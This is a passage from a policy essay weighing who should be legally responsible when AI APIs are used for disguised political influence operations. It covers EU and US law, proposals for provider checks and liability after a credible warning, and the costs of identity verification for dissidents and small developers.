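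People who want compensation have fewer options. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a voter misled by a fake newspaper would have no claim under it.

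### American law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. But the protection does not cover someone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and courts have not settled whether a company whose model writes the text has created it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they don't think it protects generative AI.

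Responsibility may depend on how much of the content the user supplied. When Stop News had ChatGPT translate a finished Russian script, the claims came from the user, and OpenAI could argue that it had only provided a tool. The Bangladeshi operator's program prompted Claude to invent the stories, so Anthropic would find it much harder to argue that someone else had supplied the claims.

Even without Section 230, a provider would be liable for an influence operation only if the person suing had a legal claim, such as defamation, and most propaganda does not defame anyone in particular. The First Amendment also protects much anonymous political speech, which makes a general ban on disguised campaigning difficult.

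State laws on frontier AI don't fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It addresses catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An influence operation would not normally come near those thresholds. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not repeal them.

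California has two narrower laws that are more useful. The first, in force since July 2019, forbids people to use a bot that deceives someone about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. It applies to whoever uses the bot. The second, the AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to 2 August 2026, requires large providers to build hidden labels into generated images, video and audio. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the labels working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them. This makes a provider act against its own customer once it knows about a specific breach, but the Act does not cover text, which limits its relevance here.

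The Federal Trade Commission has also tested how far a toolmaker is responsible under consumer law. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake reviews, and ordered it to stop offering that feature. Under new leadership, the commission set the order aside in December 2025. Posting or selling fake reviews still breaks the commission's rules, and since October 2024 it has also been illegal to sell fake followers or views for a commercial purpose. An American agency that posts as fake customers of a shop may therefore face more legal trouble than one that posts as fake supporters of a mayor. If the client is a foreign government, the agency may also have to register as its agent.

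No federal rule makes AI companies identify their API customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and it has never taken effect. Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement, but not the order behind the identity checks, which he signed in January 2021. The proposal was aimed at companies that rent out computers on which customers can run their own software. It would probably have covered an operator who rented a server to run an open-weight model, but not one who used OpenAI's API.

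### The case for holding only the customer responsible

A hypothetical agency has 50 shops and one politician among its clients. The politician pays it to write posts from made-up citizens, and it does so with the same API account it uses for the shops.

On one view, the law should punish the agency, as the EU's political advertising rules already allow, and providers can close accounts when they choose to. The agency knows who the client is, has the invoice and chose to deceive people, while the provider sees only some of the requests. People generally don't hold a phone company responsible for what fraudsters say on the phone, and wouldn't want it to listen to every call. If the provider were held responsible for the posts, it would have to read much more private material, and might refuse all political work.

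This is the simplest arrangement, and it puts the blame on the party that most deserves it. It works much better if the agency is in France than if it is in a country whose government is the client. It also relies on someone other than the provider to discover the operation, though the provider may be the only party that can see 29 accounts running one script. Under this approach, the provider could ignore them.

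Contracts that make customers responsible for everything done through their account can also be unfair. In one case, Anthropic found that criminals had taken a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Perhaps the company should have noticed the extra use, but it had not planned the attacks.

### The case for checks by the provider

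A stronger approach would require providers to check for abuse in proportion to what they can see. A developer that sells directly and stores requests could look for templates, linked accounts and instructions that describe a deception. If the developer sells through a cloud company and sees only usage figures, the cloud company would have to do most of the checking. An API customer with thousands of users would check those users. Each company would have to show that it had made a reasonable effort, not guarantee that it had stopped all propaganda.

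The provider might notice the invented agency's requests for 50 posts that must look unconnected. It could then use its contract to ask what the posts are for and who will publish them. An honest agency could answer in an afternoon. If the agency lied, the provider would have a written answer to compare with what appeared online. These checks would have had a fair chance of working on the Kenyan marketer but a poor chance of working on LKM, whose individual requests looked ordinary.

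The main difficulty is that companies can choose how much customer activity they see. If having more information brings more duties, a provider can reduce its duties by storing less and justify this as protecting privacy. The law would need to set minimum requirements for every provider, such as automatic checks at the time of a request and a few questions for customers that publish at scale. Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable, because a rule written with Google in mind could ruin a ten-person company that hosts an open-weight model.

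### The case for liability after a warning

A narrower proposal would make a provider liable only if it received a credible warning and did nothing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that host content can similarly lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal material and don't act quickly. Providers wouldn't have to search all customers' requests, and outside researchers would gain some power. All Eyes on Wagner's tips led both Anthropic and OpenAI to accounts linked to Politology, and a company that ignored such a tip would have a hard time defending itself.

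Suppose a journalist sends the provider 60 of the agency's fake profiles, along with posts that the provider can match to its own records. If the provider investigates and bans the account, it is not responsible for what the agency published. If it leaves the account open for three months without a good reason, it shares responsibility for what the agency publishes in those months, but not for anything earlier.

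People could misuse warnings to target their opponents. A government could report an agency that works for the opposition, and the provider might ban the agency to be safe. A warning should therefore have to include evidence that the provider can check, and the customer should normally have a chance to reply. The provider also needs to be able to leave an account open briefly while it looks for other accounts, as long as it records why.

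The law should not count a company's own internal alerts as warnings, at least at first. If every unexamined alert created a liability, companies would have an incentive to turn the alerts off. Fines from a regulator would also work better than lawsuits, because the harm from a few thousand fake posts is usually spread across people who each lost very little.

A duty to respond to warnings seems the best place to start, because it requires few resources and is fairly easy to prove. It would do nothing about operations that no outsider has noticed, so the provider should also run some basic checks. The agency should remain liable in every case.

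### What identity checks cost other people

Governments could instead require every API customer to prove who they are. This would help investigators connect accounts and make it harder for banned operators to return, but it would also burden honest customers.

ID checks are riskiest for dissidents, because someone who writes about their own government under a false name would have to show an ID issued by that government. Anthropic says that it doesn't hold the ID images itself (Persona does) or use identity data to train its models. But it also says that it may disclose verification data when a valid legal process requires it. That condition might not reassure someone in a country with politicised courts. When Anthropic introduced the checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that even some users with less to fear worried about how the companies would store their data.

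For a small developer, the more likely problem is a mistake during verification. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user named ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of a physical ID. The check failed, and the site then showed a message that verification was no longer available to that organisation. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result, although some users may get a chance to retry or appeal. A large company has staff to deal with this and probably a contact at OpenAI. Anthropic's approach is better because people who run out of attempts can contact its support team.

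It can also be hard for outsiders to tell what a check has achieved. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa described a start-up founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code the same week Anthropic introduced its new policy. The founder did not know whether the policy was the reason.

Providers could limit the harm by checking only their biggest customers, but this would miss most influence operations. Generating all of LKM's articles would have cost $535 at the highest price in the earlier estimate, or about $130 a month over four months. A spending threshold low enough to catch LKM might also catch a student with a moderately popular app.

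Providers would do better to ask for identification when an account shows several signs of coordinated publishing, and to accept more than one kind of proof. For example, a press-freedom group could vouch for an exiled journalist without giving the provider the journalist's name. Some operators would find a group willing to lie for them, and the provider would then have to stop trusting that group.
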